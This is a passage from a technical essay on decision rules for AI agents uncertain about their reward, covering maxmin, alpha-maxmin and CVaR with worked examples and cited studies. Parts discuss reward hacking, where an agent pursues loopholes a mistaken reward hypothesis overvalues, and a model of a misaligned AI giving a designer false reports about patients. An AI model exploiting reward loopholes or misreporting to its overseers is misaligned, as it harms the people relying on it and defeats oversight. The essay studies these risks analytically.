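Take the ε-contaminated set from the previous section, which contains every distribution (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the posterior and Q is free. The lowest expected value puts all of Q on the policy's worst hypothesis, so

score(π) = (1 − ε) · (posterior mean of V) + ε · (lowest V)

This is 5.2 − 25.2ε for the bold policy and 4.1 − 8.1ε for the moderate one.

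| ε | Bold | Moderate | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 4.10 | 0 | Bold |
| 0.05 | 3.94 | 3.70 | 0 | Bold |
| 0.1 | 2.68 | 3.29 | 0 | Moderate |
| 0.3 | −2.36 | 1.67 | 0 | Moderate |
| 0.6 | −9.92 | −0.76 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | −20 | −4 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent switches from bold to moderate at ε ≈ 0.064 and from moderate to nothing at ε ≈ 0.506. Neither expected reward nor Wald's rule ever picks the moderate policy here, though many people probably would.

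### Hedging by mixing

Suppose there are two hypotheses and two policies. The first policy is worth 8 under the first hypothesis and −2 under the second, and the second policy is worth −2 and 8. Each has a worst case of −2. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 3 under either hypothesis, so its worst case is 3. A maxmin agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either policy, which is an example of uncertainty aversion. An agent that maximises expected reward never gains from such a coin toss, because a mixture's expected value lies between those of its parts.

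Mixing helps only if the policies do worst under different hypotheses. In the running example, both the bold and the moderate policy do worst under r3, so no mixture improves on the best worst-case value in the table above.

The coin revives Raiffa's objection to Ellsberg, because after the toss the agent holds a policy with a worst case of −2. If it can also do nothing for a sure 0, a maxmin agent that reconsiders after the toss will drop that policy, so it has to commit to the mixture to benefit from the hedge. It can also spread the randomness over the whole run instead of tossing one coin at the start. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) cites a 2008 theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that every mixture of policies has the same value as some single policy that randomises at each step. If the run consists of many short, similar tasks, such a policy may earn close to 3 per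 task in practice as well as on average.

### Computing a maxmin policy

Maxmin is a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and an imagined adversary picks a distribution from C. If we describe the policy by its discounted action frequencies u(s, a), the agent's expected reward is linear in each player's choice, so von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. It follows that C contains a *least favourable* distribution under which the maxmin policy also maximizes expected reward.

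So a maxmin agent can look like an expected-reward agent with a pessimistic posterior, but the two can choose differently. In the hedging example, the least favourable distribution gives each hypothesis probability one half, and under it both policies and every mixture of them are worth 3. An expected-reward agent with those beliefs could choose any of them, but a maxmin agent chooses the even mixture, because all the others have a worst case below 3.

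For Wald's rule over a finite list of hypotheses r_i, the agent can find its policy with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently:

maximise z, subject to

Σ_{s,a} u(s, a) · r_i(s, a) ≥ z for every hypothesis r_i

Σ_a u(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} u(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every situation s′

u(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint keeps z at or below the policy's value under every hypothesis. The second, a flow condition, requires the agent to act in each situation exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. For the ε-contaminated set, we keep the constraints and maximise (1 − ε) · u·r̄ + εz, where r̄ is the posterior mean reward.

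Dividing each u(s, a) by the total for situation s turns the solution into a policy. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same construction for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and assigns equal probability to every action in situations that the solution never reaches.

The program needs a variable for every pair of situation and action, which is too many for large problems. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) instead uses *repeated play*, in which one learning algorithm improves the policy while another adjusts the costs against it. The proof bounds the final error by how far each algorithm falls short of its best fixed choice in hindsight, plus a statistical error from having only finitely many expert demonstrations.

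### Where the minimum is taken

A designer can let the adversary choose once for the whole policy, once for each complete run or output, or again at every step:

- whole policy: min_r E[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)]
- each run or output: E[min_r Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)]
- each step: E[Σ_t min_r r(s_t, a_t)]

No line is higher than the one above it, because an adversary that may choose separately can also make the same choice every time.

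The difference matters for hedging. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to choose between two outputs. The first is worth 8 under one hypothesis and −2 under the other, and the second is worth −2 and 8. The coin toss has an expected reward of 3 under either hypothesis, so the minimum over the whole policy is 3. If the designer instead scores each output by its own lowest reward, both outputs get −2, so the coin toss also gets −2 and hedging has no benefit.

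Taking the minimum at each step is the easiest to compute. It replaces the hypotheses with one pessimistic reward function, r_min(s, a) = min_r r(s, a), and any ordinary planning method then works. That function may combine the worst features of several hypotheses and match none of them. A set of reward functions is *rectangular* if the adversary can choose the reward in each situation independently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) notes that early work on robust reinforcement learning relied on rectangular sets because they allow efficient algorithms, although the resulting policies are conservative.

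The least cautious version, which takes one minimum for the whole route, isn't always the best in practice. Taking the minimum at each step did better in the gridworld tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, probably because the sampling was rough. At each step, it's enough that some sample penalises the terrain there, whereas with one minimum for the whole route, a single sample has to get the worst case right for every terrain at once.

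### Early uses in reward learning

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire brought the game-theoretic approach to *apprenticeship learning*, in which an agent tries to perform at least as well as an expert whose reward function it doesn't know, in 2007. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and the agent maximises its lowest gain over the expert across a set W of possible weights:

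max_π min_{w ∈ W} [w · Φ(π) − w · Φ(expert)]

Here Φ lists how much of each feature a policy accumulates.

The choice of W determines how much the agent can gain in the worst case. Syed and Schapire required the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, whereas Abbeel and Ng (2004) had allowed any weights within a ball, including negative ones. Suppose the expert's feature totals are (2, 3) and the agent can reach (3, 4). With non-negative weights, the agent gains exactly 1 whatever the weights are. With a ball of radius 1, both weights can be negative, and the worst case is a loss of about 1.41. The agent's best worst-case option is then to copy the expert's feature totals. As with a reward and its negative in the previous section, knowing whether each feature is desirable lets a worst-case agent improve on the status quo.

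Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning in their 2017 experiments on inverse reward design. Their gridworld, Lavaland, has target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The designer writes a proxy reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contain lava (5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass). The robot samples reward functions from its posterior and chooses the route whose worst-case reward over the sample is highest. The experimenters compared how often this robot touched lava with how often a robot that took the proxy literally did.

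In two simple conditions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One tested side effects, with a proxy that gave no useful guidance about lava. The other tested reward hacking, with two sensors that agreed during training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot largely avoided the lava in both conditions, and in the second it headed for targets on which the sensors agreed.

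Two harder conditions replaced these features with 50 noisy measurements. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for targets, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot about lava. When the proxy was a linear function of the raw measurements, fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, the results were about as good as in the simple conditions. When the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as a target.

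These experiments support the whole method more than they support maxmin. They compared the method with a robot that had no uncertainty, so they don't separate the benefit of inferring a posterior from the benefit of planning for the worst case. The planner also depended on which reward value the experimenters chose as a reference point. Of the three they tried, the average features from training worked best.

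Another weakness of taking the worst case over samples is that the number of samples implicitly sets how cautious the agent is. In the running example, if the agent draws ten hypotheses from the posterior, there is a 0.9¹⁰ (about 35%) chance that none of them is r3, in which case it takes the bold policy. Otherwise it does nothing. With 50 samples, the chance of missing r3 falls to about 0.5%. The agent never takes the moderate policy, regardless of the number of samples.

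### Proxies correlated with the true reward

Liu and colleagues apply maxmin to an infinite set of reward functions. The agent has a proxy reward and a *reference policy*, an existing policy that behaves acceptably. The set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is κ (r in their paper), measured over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They build on *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), a 2025 method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

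The worst case has an exact formula. Scale all rewards so that the reference policy scores 0 and the standard deviation under it is 1. Let m be the policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how far its action frequencies differ from the reference policy's. Then

worst case = κm − √(1 − κ²) · √(χ² − m²)

The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts. The adversary controls the rest and directs it against the change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for, which has size √(χ² − m²). With κ = 0.6, m = 2 and χ² = 5, the worst case is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A policy with the same proxy score but χ² = 13 has a worst case of 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. A policy with a positive proxy score beats the reference policy in the worst case exactly when m²/χ² exceeds 1 − κ², so the weaker the correlation, the more closely the change in behaviour has to follow the proxy.

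The formula covers only what the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the correlation imposes no constraint, and the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily bad.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In Traffic, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward concerns commuting time. In Pandemic, the proxy omits political costs. In Glucose, it uses a patient's expected costs instead of a health measure, and in Tomato, it gives a false bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a 70-million-parameter language model supplies the proxy for an 8-billion-parameter one. The table gives average rewards on the scale where the reference policy scores 0.

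| Environment | κ in training | True reward, max-min | True reward, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | Worst case, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 12.70 | 16.91 | −268 | −19,600 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 1.25 | −1.04 | −63 | −5,310,000 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,300 | 6,000 | −1.71 | −27.54 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 4.56 | 6.28 | −1.37 | −1.51 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 5.38 | 8.30 | −0.10 | −1.84 |

Max-min had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment but a lower true reward in Traffic, Tomato and RLHF. Neither comparison is entirely fair. ORPO's designers tuned it on the true reward, which a real developer can't observe. The worst-case results are calculated over the set that max-min trained on, and they leave out visits to situations that the reference policy never reached.

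The reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0, but every trained policy in the table has a negative one. By the maxmin criterion, the agent should therefore have kept the reference policy in all five environments. The trained policies can't be exact maxmin solutions, so their gains in true reward don't show that strict maxmin would have produced those gains.

### Is the rule too cautious?

Critics usually complain that maxmin rejects good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Defenders answer that the rule is fine but the set is too wide. Gilboa and colleagues formalize this answer. If the Caution axiom is dropped and uncertainty aversion is added, their axioms still lead to maxmin, but over a set that can be smaller than the one the evidence allows.

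The answer works well for the pot of gold because it doesn't make the agent too cautious. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth 50 with probability p and −50 otherwise, and ignoring it is worth 0. Under Wald's rule, the agent ignores the object unless p is 1. With an ε-contaminated set at ε = 0.1, the agent approaches whenever p is above about 0.56.

Liu and colleagues offer some experimental support with a second version of their method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. Narrowing the set in this way raised the policy's true reward from 12.70 to 16.46 in Traffic and from 1.25 to 3.65 in Pandemic. The worst cases over the narrower set were also positive, at 0.20 and 0.65, so here the agent did have a guaranteed gain over the reference policy. The guarantee failed when the assumption of known features did not hold. When the evaluation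 used the features of the true reward, some of which the agent had never seen in training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

They also varied κ, where a low value means a wide set. At κ = 0.1 the agent earned a lower true reward than the reference policy in all four environments they tested. In Tomato it scored 0.13 in the original units, against 5.96 for the reference policy and 8.24 for the agent at κ = 0.4. They attribute the poor results to excessive caution. Errors in estimating χ² or in training the policy seem a likelier cause, because I(f)-style pessimism should at worst leave the agent with the reference policy. Unless the real correlation was below 0.1, an exact solution that stayed within familiar situations could not have done worse than that policy.

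The reply that the set is too wide also depends partly on how the criterion is described. The contaminated score, (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times the lowest value, is both strict maxmin over a small set and a compromise between expected reward and Wald's rule over all the hypotheses. The agent makes the same choices under either description, so shrinking the set and softening the rule can be the same change. Either way, the designer still has to justify ε.

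Even with a small ε, a far-fetched hypothesis can determine the agent's choice. For example, a fourth hypothesis might have a posterior probability of zero and imply that the bold and moderate policies both earn −1,000, while doing nothing still earns 0. At ε = 0.01, adding this hypothesis lowers the bold policy's score from about 4.9 to −4.9 and the moderate policy's from about 4.0 to −5.9, so the agent does nothing because of a possibility that its evidence rules out. The remedy is to use a set of distributions that limits how much probability any one hypothesis can gain. Conditional value at risk is maxmin over a set of this kind.

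## Alpha-maxmin and the Hurwicz criterion

A maxmin agent gives a policy no credit for how well it might turn out. In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, proposed a rule that does. It scores a policy by

α · min_r V(π, r) + (1 − α) · max_r V(π, r)

where α is the weight on the worst case. At α = 1 this is Wald's rule, and at α = 0 the agent picks the policy with the highest value under any hypothesis. Hurwicz meant the rule for people whose evidence is too thin to support probabilities, so the posterior plays no part in it.

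In the running example, the bold policy scores 10 − 30α, the moderate policy scores 6 − 10α, and doing nothing scores 0. The bold policy scores highest when α is below 0.2, the moderate policy when α is between 0.2 and 0.6, and doing nothing when α is above 0.6.

*Alpha-maxmin expected utility* extends the rule to a set C of probability distributions over the hypotheses:

α · min_{P ∈ C} E_P[V(π, r)] + (1 − α) · max_{P ∈ C} E_P[V(π, r)]

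For the ε-contaminated set, the alpha-maxmin score is (1 − ε) times the posterior mean plus ε times the Hurwicz score. At ε = 0.1, the bold policy scores 5.68 − 3α and the moderate policy scores 4.29 − α, so the agent chooses the bold policy when α is below about 0.70 and the moderate policy when α is above it. The agent never chooses to do nothing, because the posterior mean makes up 90% of the score.

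### Why only the extremes count

Hurwicz was at least as interested in a broader question, namely which rules look only at a policy's best and worst values. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his answer, with four conditions:

- The ranking of policies is reflexive and transitive.
- A policy that is worth at least as much under every hypothesis ranks at least as high, and one that is worth more under every hypothesis ranks higher.
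- Rearranging a policy's values among the hypotheses makes no difference.
- If neither of two policies distinguishes between two hypotheses, merging those hypotheses doesn't change how the policies rank.

Together they imply that two policies with the same lowest and highest values must tie. For example, we can compare the moderate policy, with values −4, 3 and 6, to two others, X with −4, −4 and 6, and Y with −4, 6 and 6. We can rearrange Y as 6, 6 and −4. Neither X nor Y then distinguishes between the first two hypotheses, so we can merge them, which leaves X with −4 and 6 and Y with 6 and −4. These are rearrangements of each other, so X and Y tie. The moderate policy ranks no lower than X and no higher than Y, so it ties with both, and it would do so with any middle value from −4 to 6.

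Y dominates X, yet the agent is indifferent between them. If we strengthen the second condition so that Y must rank higher, the four conditions contradict each other. A weaker response is to use dominance to break ties, as with maxmin.

An agent with a posterior should resist the condition on rearranging values, because moving the bold policy's −20 from r3 (probability 0.1) to r1 (probability 0.6) ought to matter. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) intended their axioms in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* to describe complete ignorance, which they distinguish from giving every state an equal probability. If a designer splits r1 into two hypotheses, its total probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when all hypotheses are equally likely, but the lowest and highest values stay the same. Alpha-maxmin over a smaller set C can use what the agent knows about the probabilities.

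The four conditions don't fix the weights, which could vary with the gap between the extremes. A constant α requires something like the previous section's certainty independence axiom, under which shifting or rescaling a policy's values shifts or rescales its score in the same way. Let 1 − α be the score of a policy with extremes 0 and 1. Then a policy with extremes m and M scores m + (M − m)(1 − α), which equals αm + (1 − α)M.

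### What α measures

Economists usually read C as the ambiguity that the agent perceives and α as its attitude to that ambiguity. Unfortunately, the agent's choices don't reveal the two separately. Suppose C is symmetric around a central distribution and has radius R. A policy's expected value then ranges from its central mean minus Rs to its central mean plus Rs, where s measures how much its value varies across the hypotheses. The score is

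central mean − (2α − 1) · R · s

so only the product (2α − 1)R affects the choice. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gives an example in which α = 1 with radius 1/16, α = 3/4 with radius 1/8 and α = 5/8 with radius 1/4 all describe the same preferences. Going from 5/8 towards 1/2 would require a set so large that it included negative probabilities. At exactly α = 1/2 the last term vanishes, and the agent maximises expected reward under the central distribution however much ambiguity it perceives.

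The problem also arises with asymmetric sets. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, prove that when C contains more than one distribution, choices determine whether α is above, below or equal to 1/2, but can be consistent with a range of values, each paired with a different set. A designer who wants to copy the overseer's caution therefore can't infer α from the overseer's choices without independent evidence of what the overseer believes.

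This makes no difference to the agent's choice of policy until the agent learns something. In an example from Frick and colleagues, there are three hypotheses, and the second and third are always equally likely. One agent has α = 1 and thinks the first hypothesis has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Another has α = 3/4 and thinks the probability is between 1/6 and 5/6. Before learning anything, they rank all policies identically. For instance, a policy worth 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 otherwise scores 3.33 for both.

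Evidence then rules out the third hypothesis, and each agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The first agent's range becomes 1/2 to 4/5, and the second's 2/7 to 10/11. The same policy now scores 5 for the first agent and about 4.42 for the second, so only the second would swap it for a guaranteed 4.7.

### The dispute over the axioms

In 2004, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to separate the ambiguity an agent perceives from its attitude toward that ambiguity, using only its choices. They called one act *unambiguously* better than another if mixing both with any third act, in any proportion, never reverses the ranking. These unambiguous rankings determine a set of distributions, which they took to represent the perceived ambiguity. If the agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than uncertainty aversion, it values each act by a weighted average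 of the act's lowest and highest expected utilities over this set, with a weight that may differ from act to act. A further axiom makes the weight constant.

Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The α-MEU model*, found that with finitely many states the constant-weight version allows only α = 0 or α = 1. (Frick and colleagues point out a trivial exception, a set with one distribution.) To see what goes wrong, suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, α is 3/4, and the probability of A ranges from 1/6 to 5/6. When the agent scores a policy that does better under A, it behaves as if A had probability 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 1/3. When the policy does better under B, the effective probability of A is 2/3. The robust rankings therefore reveal a range from 1/3 to 2/3, narrower than the original, and over that range the agent is an ordinary maxmin agent.

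This result matters for reward learning because an agent with a finite list of reward hypotheses has finitely many states. It may not apply to an infinite list, since a 2009 version of the comment by Eichberger and colleagues includes an example on the interval from 0 to 1 that satisfies the axioms.

Later work repairs the foundation in several ways, one of which is to restrict the shape of the set C. In 2007, Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant did this for a rule that blends the worst outcome, the best outcome and the mean, which is the formula for the ε-contaminated set above.

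Frick and colleagues instead identify C from a second, uncontroversial ranking that the agent has besides the one it acts on, as in the derivation of maxmin from unanimity. They replace the Caution axiom, which produced all of maxmin's pessimism, with a weaker condition: if one policy has both a higher worst-case and a higher best-case expected value than another, the agent must choose it. With the background axioms, this yields alpha-maxmin with a unique C and, unless C has only one distribution, a unique α. The result also determines which set to update, although α may change with what the agent learns.

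Hartmann works with a single ranking and gives axioms for each fixed α other than 1/2. The proof recovers the worst case from the agent's scores for a policy and for its mirror image, in which every value changes sign:

worst case = [α · score(policy) + (1 − α) · score(mirror image)] / (2α − 1)

In the two-hypothesis example above, a policy worth 12 under A and 0 under B scores 4, and a policy worth −12 under A and 0 under B scores −8. From these scores, the formula correctly gives the lowest expected value of the first policy as (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2, which equals 12/6. But the formula requires α as an input, and a different α with a different set of probabilities would fit the same scores.

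Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, also obtain a unique α. Their agent starts with a partial ranking that puts one policy above another only when the worst-case and best-case comparisons agree, and then completes it. The worst case and the best case can come from different, overlapping sets of distributions. These results make α meaningful, but a designer still has to choose its value by judging how much caution the overseer would want.

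### When hedging loses its value

Under maxmin, mixing two equally good policies never hurts. Under alpha-maxmin it can hurt for any α below 1. Take three hypotheses and no information about their probabilities:

| Policy | A | B | D | Score | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10(1 − α) | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − α) | 2 |
| Even mixture | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5(1 − α) | 1 |

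The mixture halves the best case and leaves the worst case at 0, so an agent that gives the best case any weight prefers one of the two policies to the mixture. The score is therefore not concave. The hedge in the previous section mixes a policy worth 8 and −2 with another worth −2 and 8. Each policy scores 8 − 10α and the mixture is worth 3 for certain, so the agent prefers the hedge only when α is above 1/2.

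Hartmann shows that for α above 1/2 a loss of this kind always comes with a gain elsewhere. If we reverse the signs of all the values in the table, each policy scores −8 at α = 0.8 and the mixture scores −4. Mixing therefore lowers the agent's score by 1 on the original pair and raises it by 4 on the pair with reversed signs. This partly defends the theory, but it doesn't help an agent that faces only the original pair.

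Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes alpha-maxmin as a game between an optimistic self and a pessimistic self. Each picks a distribution from C, and the agent evaluates the policy under a blend of the two distributions. This helps explain why alpha-maxmin is harder to optimise than maxmin, in which the agent maximises and an adversary minimises. In alpha-maxmin the optimistic self also maximises, so the policy and the favourable distribution can reinforce each other.

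For a finite list of hypotheses, the Hurwicz rule can still be solved exactly. The method takes one hypothesis r_j as the best case, keeps the constraints of the maxmin linear program and maximises αz + (1 − α) · u · r_j. It repeats this for every j and keeps the best result, which takes one linear program per hypothesis. This doesn't work for a continuous set, where a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck. Suppose the second policy in the table earned 12 under B instead of 10. An agent that started with 60% of the first policy and 40% of the second would earn 6 under A and 4.8 under B. Its best case would be A, so it would move towards the first policy and never find the better one. Symmetric sets with α of at least 1/2 avoid this problem, because the agent is then equivalent to a maxmin agent with a smaller set.

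### The best case of a learned reward

The best-case term is more worrying when the reward is learned, because it counts a policy's value under the hypothesis most favourable to that policy, and that hypothesis may be wrong.

We can add to the running example a fourth hypothesis that has a posterior probability of 0.001 and agrees with r1 about the three original policies. A new policy exploits a loophole and is worth −1 under r1, r2 and r3 but 60 under the fourth hypothesis. An agent that maximises expected reward rejects this policy because its expected value is about −0.94, and Wald's rule rejects it because its worst case, −1, is below the 0 from doing nothing. The Hurwicz rule chooses it over doing nothing solely because of its best case, even at α = 0.9, which sounds cautious. Its score is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 60 = 5.1.

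Raising α only raises the threshold. The loophole beats doing nothing if the stray hypothesis assigns it a value above 9 at α = 0.9, or above 99 at α = 0.99. An agent that searches over many policies is likely to find ones that some hypothesis badly overvalues, which is how reward hacking tends to arise in practice. Under maxmin, a single mistaken hypothesis can make the agent pass up a good policy, and under alpha-maxmin it can also make the agent pursue a bad one.

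If C contains every distribution over a reward r and its negative, −r, a policy worth V under r scores (1 − 2α)|V|. When α is above 1/2, the agent prefers a policy worth 0. When α is below 1/2, it prefers the largest |V|, so it would choose a policy worth −15 under r over one worth 10.

Smaller sets reduce the danger. With the ε-contaminated set at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the loophole wins only if its value under the stray hypothesis exceeds about 400. Bardier and colleagues also allow two separate sets, so a designer could use a wide one for the worst case and a narrow one for the best case. If the best-case set excluded the fourth hypothesis, the loophole's best case would be −1. The designer would still have to decide which hypotheses to trust enough to count in a policy's favour.

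### The case for some optimism

Pure worst-case choice still isn't necessarily right, because it can ignore the benefits an agent misses by doing nothing. Under r1, which has probability 0.6, an idle agent forgoes a gain of 6 or 10, and Wald's rule gives that no weight. The rule does account for harm caused by inactivity. If doing nothing were worth −5 under r1, its worst case would be below the moderate policy's −4, and the agent would act.

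Avoiding ambiguity can also conflict with other aims, such as fairness. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a planner deciding how to protect three buildings against earthquakes. Fully protecting two and leaving the third to collapse makes the total loss certain. Giving each building a two-thirds chance of survival is fairer, but how many collapse together then depends on geology that the planner doesn't understand. Blanchet and colleagues use alpha-maxmin to show that a planner who prefers equity also likes either ambiguity or risk.

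People aren't always averse to ambiguity. Xia cites experiments from 1991 in which people sought it out when they considered themselves knowledgeable. These findings give only weak support for building the same attitude into a machine, whose confidence in a learned reward may be misplaced.

These arguments support giving some credit for gains, but that credit doesn't have to come from the best case. Maxmin over the ε-contaminated set already chooses the moderate policy for ε between about 0.064 and 0.506. The posterior mean in its score credits each gain in proportion to its probability, so an improbable hypothesis does little to raise a policy's score. If the agent's posterior is even roughly trustworthy, this seems the safer way to add optimism. The best-case term is easier to justify when no posterior is defensible, but that is also when a mistaken hypothesis is hardest to spot.

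### Weighing an aligned AI against a misaligned one

A person who consults an AI can use the same weighting. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who decides which patient attributes to show an AI before asking it who needs a treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. The AI knows how the attributes relate to need, and aims either to help the designer or to do harm. The designer can check only that the AI's report agrees with existing data, and maximises α times the worst-case payoff plus (1 − α) times the best-case payoff.

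Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients in need, the AI reports this, and the payoff is 0.4. A misaligned AI could instead report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That matches the known total, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the designer treats the larger group, where nobody needs it, and gets −0.6.

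The designer can limit the damage by revealing an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. To get the others treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which would exceed the known 40%. The worst and best cases are then close to −0.2 and 0.2. Comparing the scores gives the designer's choice:

| Weight on the worst case | What the designer reveals | Worst case | Best case |
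|---|---|---|---|
| α below 1/3 | the full split | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| α from 1/3 to 1/2 | an attribute that isolates just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| α above 1/2 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the intermediate option disappears, and the designer switches from full trust to none at α = 1/2. With several groups of patients, the designer hedges first in the group where hedging sacrifices least. Fudenberg and Liang's formula puts the switch to hedging at α = 0.125 for a group in which 65% need treatment, but at about 0.48 for a group in which 52% do, because a safe attribute could isolate only 4% of patients in the second group.

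Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading α as the probability that the AI is misaligned, which would make the designer an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. α is then clearer than it is for an agent weighing reward hypotheses, for whom the worst case need not have a probability. But their worst case combines a hostile AI with an unfavourable relation between attributes and need, and their best case assumes that both the AI and the relation are favourable. The model also leaves out partly aligned AIs and repeated interactions with the same AI.

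In an extension, the designer can also limit how strongly the attributes could count for or against treatment. If 30% of patients need treatment, the AI is then worth using until α reaches about 0.71, instead of 0.5. At α = 0.5, the designer looks for an attribute that could identify about 16% of patients as certain to need treatment, while about 16% of the remaining patients would still need it. A hostile AI can then do less harm, because some of the patients it wrongly singles out will need treatment anyway.

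## Conditional value at risk over reward hypotheses

Unlike the Hurwicz rule, conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the posterior into account. It is a policy's average value over the worst fraction q of the posterior, so at q = 0.2 only the worst fifth counts. At q = 1 CVaR equals expected reward, and as q falls towards zero, maximizing CVaR approaches Wald's rule.

### Value at risk and the average beyond it

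If we draw r from the posterior, V(π, r) is a random number. Its *value at risk* (VaR) at tail fraction q is the largest number x such that the policy is worth at least x with probability at least 1 − q. In the running example at q = 0.2, this is 4 for the bold policy, 3 for the moderate one and 0 for doing nothing. An agent that maximises VaR takes the bold policy, and would do so even if the loss under r3 were 20 million instead of 20, because VaR does not depend on how bad the tail is. The agent does nothing when q is below 0.1 and takes the bold policy when q is above 0.1. Brown and colleagues point out that finding the policy with the highest VaR is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

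CVaR averages the values in the tail. For the moderate policy at q = 0.2, the worst fifth of the posterior consists of r3, with probability 0.1 and value −4, and another 0.1 taken from r2, with value 3. The average is (−0.4 + 0.3)/0.2 = −0.5.

| q | Bold | Moderate | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | −4 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.2 | −8 | −0.5 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.3 | −4 | 0.67 | 0 | Moderate |
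| 0.4 | −2 | 1.25 | 0 | Moderate |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | Moderate |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.63 | 0 | Bold |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0 | Bold |

The agent switches from doing nothing to the moderate policy at q ≈ 0.233 and to the bold policy at q = 0.725.

### A formula for discrete posteriors

Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of the values at or below the VaR. That works for continuous distributions, but a reward posterior is usually a finite list of hypotheses. At q = 0.2 the moderate policy's VaR is 3, and the hypotheses under which it earns 3 or less have a total probability of 0.4, twice the intended 0.2. The average over those hypotheses is 1.25, while the correct CVaR is −0.5, so an agent using the textbook definition would pick the moderate policy when it should do nothing.

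In 2000, Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that works for any distribution. With p_i for the probability of hypothesis i and v_i for the policy's value under it,

CVaR_q = max_σ { σ − (1/q) Σ_i p_i · max(0, σ − v_i) }

As σ rises, the first term grows at rate 1, and the second grows at a rate equal to the probability of the hypotheses below σ, divided by q. The expression therefore rises until that probability reaches q and then falls. At the peak, σ is the VaR. Hypotheses below σ count in full, and the one at σ fills the rest of the tail. The peak always lies at one of the v_i, so a computer only has to try those. For the moderate policy at q = 0.2, the candidates −4, 3 and 6 give −4, −0.5 and −3.5, and the largest is −0.5.

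### CVaR as maxmin over a capped set

CVaR is also the lowest expected value the policy can have if an adversary may change the posterior but may not raise any probability by more than a factor of 1/q:

CVaR_q = min_w Σ_i w_i v_i, where Σ_i w_i = 1 and 0 ≤ w_i ≤ p_i/q

The proof is short. For any such weights and any σ,

Σ w_i v_i = σ − Σ w_i (σ − v_i)

≥ σ − Σ w_i · max(0, σ − v_i)

≥ σ − (1/q) Σ p_i · max(0, σ − v_i)

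The first inequality holds because σ − v_i is never larger than max(0, σ − v_i), and the second because w_i is at most p_i/q. The last line is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev maximise, so no reweighting gives less than the CVaR. The adversary can reach the CVaR by starting with the worst hypothesis and giving each one its cap, p_i/q, until the weights add up to one. If σ is the value of the last hypothesis to receive any weight, both inequalities become equalities.

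At q = 0.4, the caps are 0.25 for r3 and 0.75 for r2. These sum to 1, so r1 gets no weight. The worst weights are therefore (0, 0.75, 0.25), and the moderate policy is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, as in the table.

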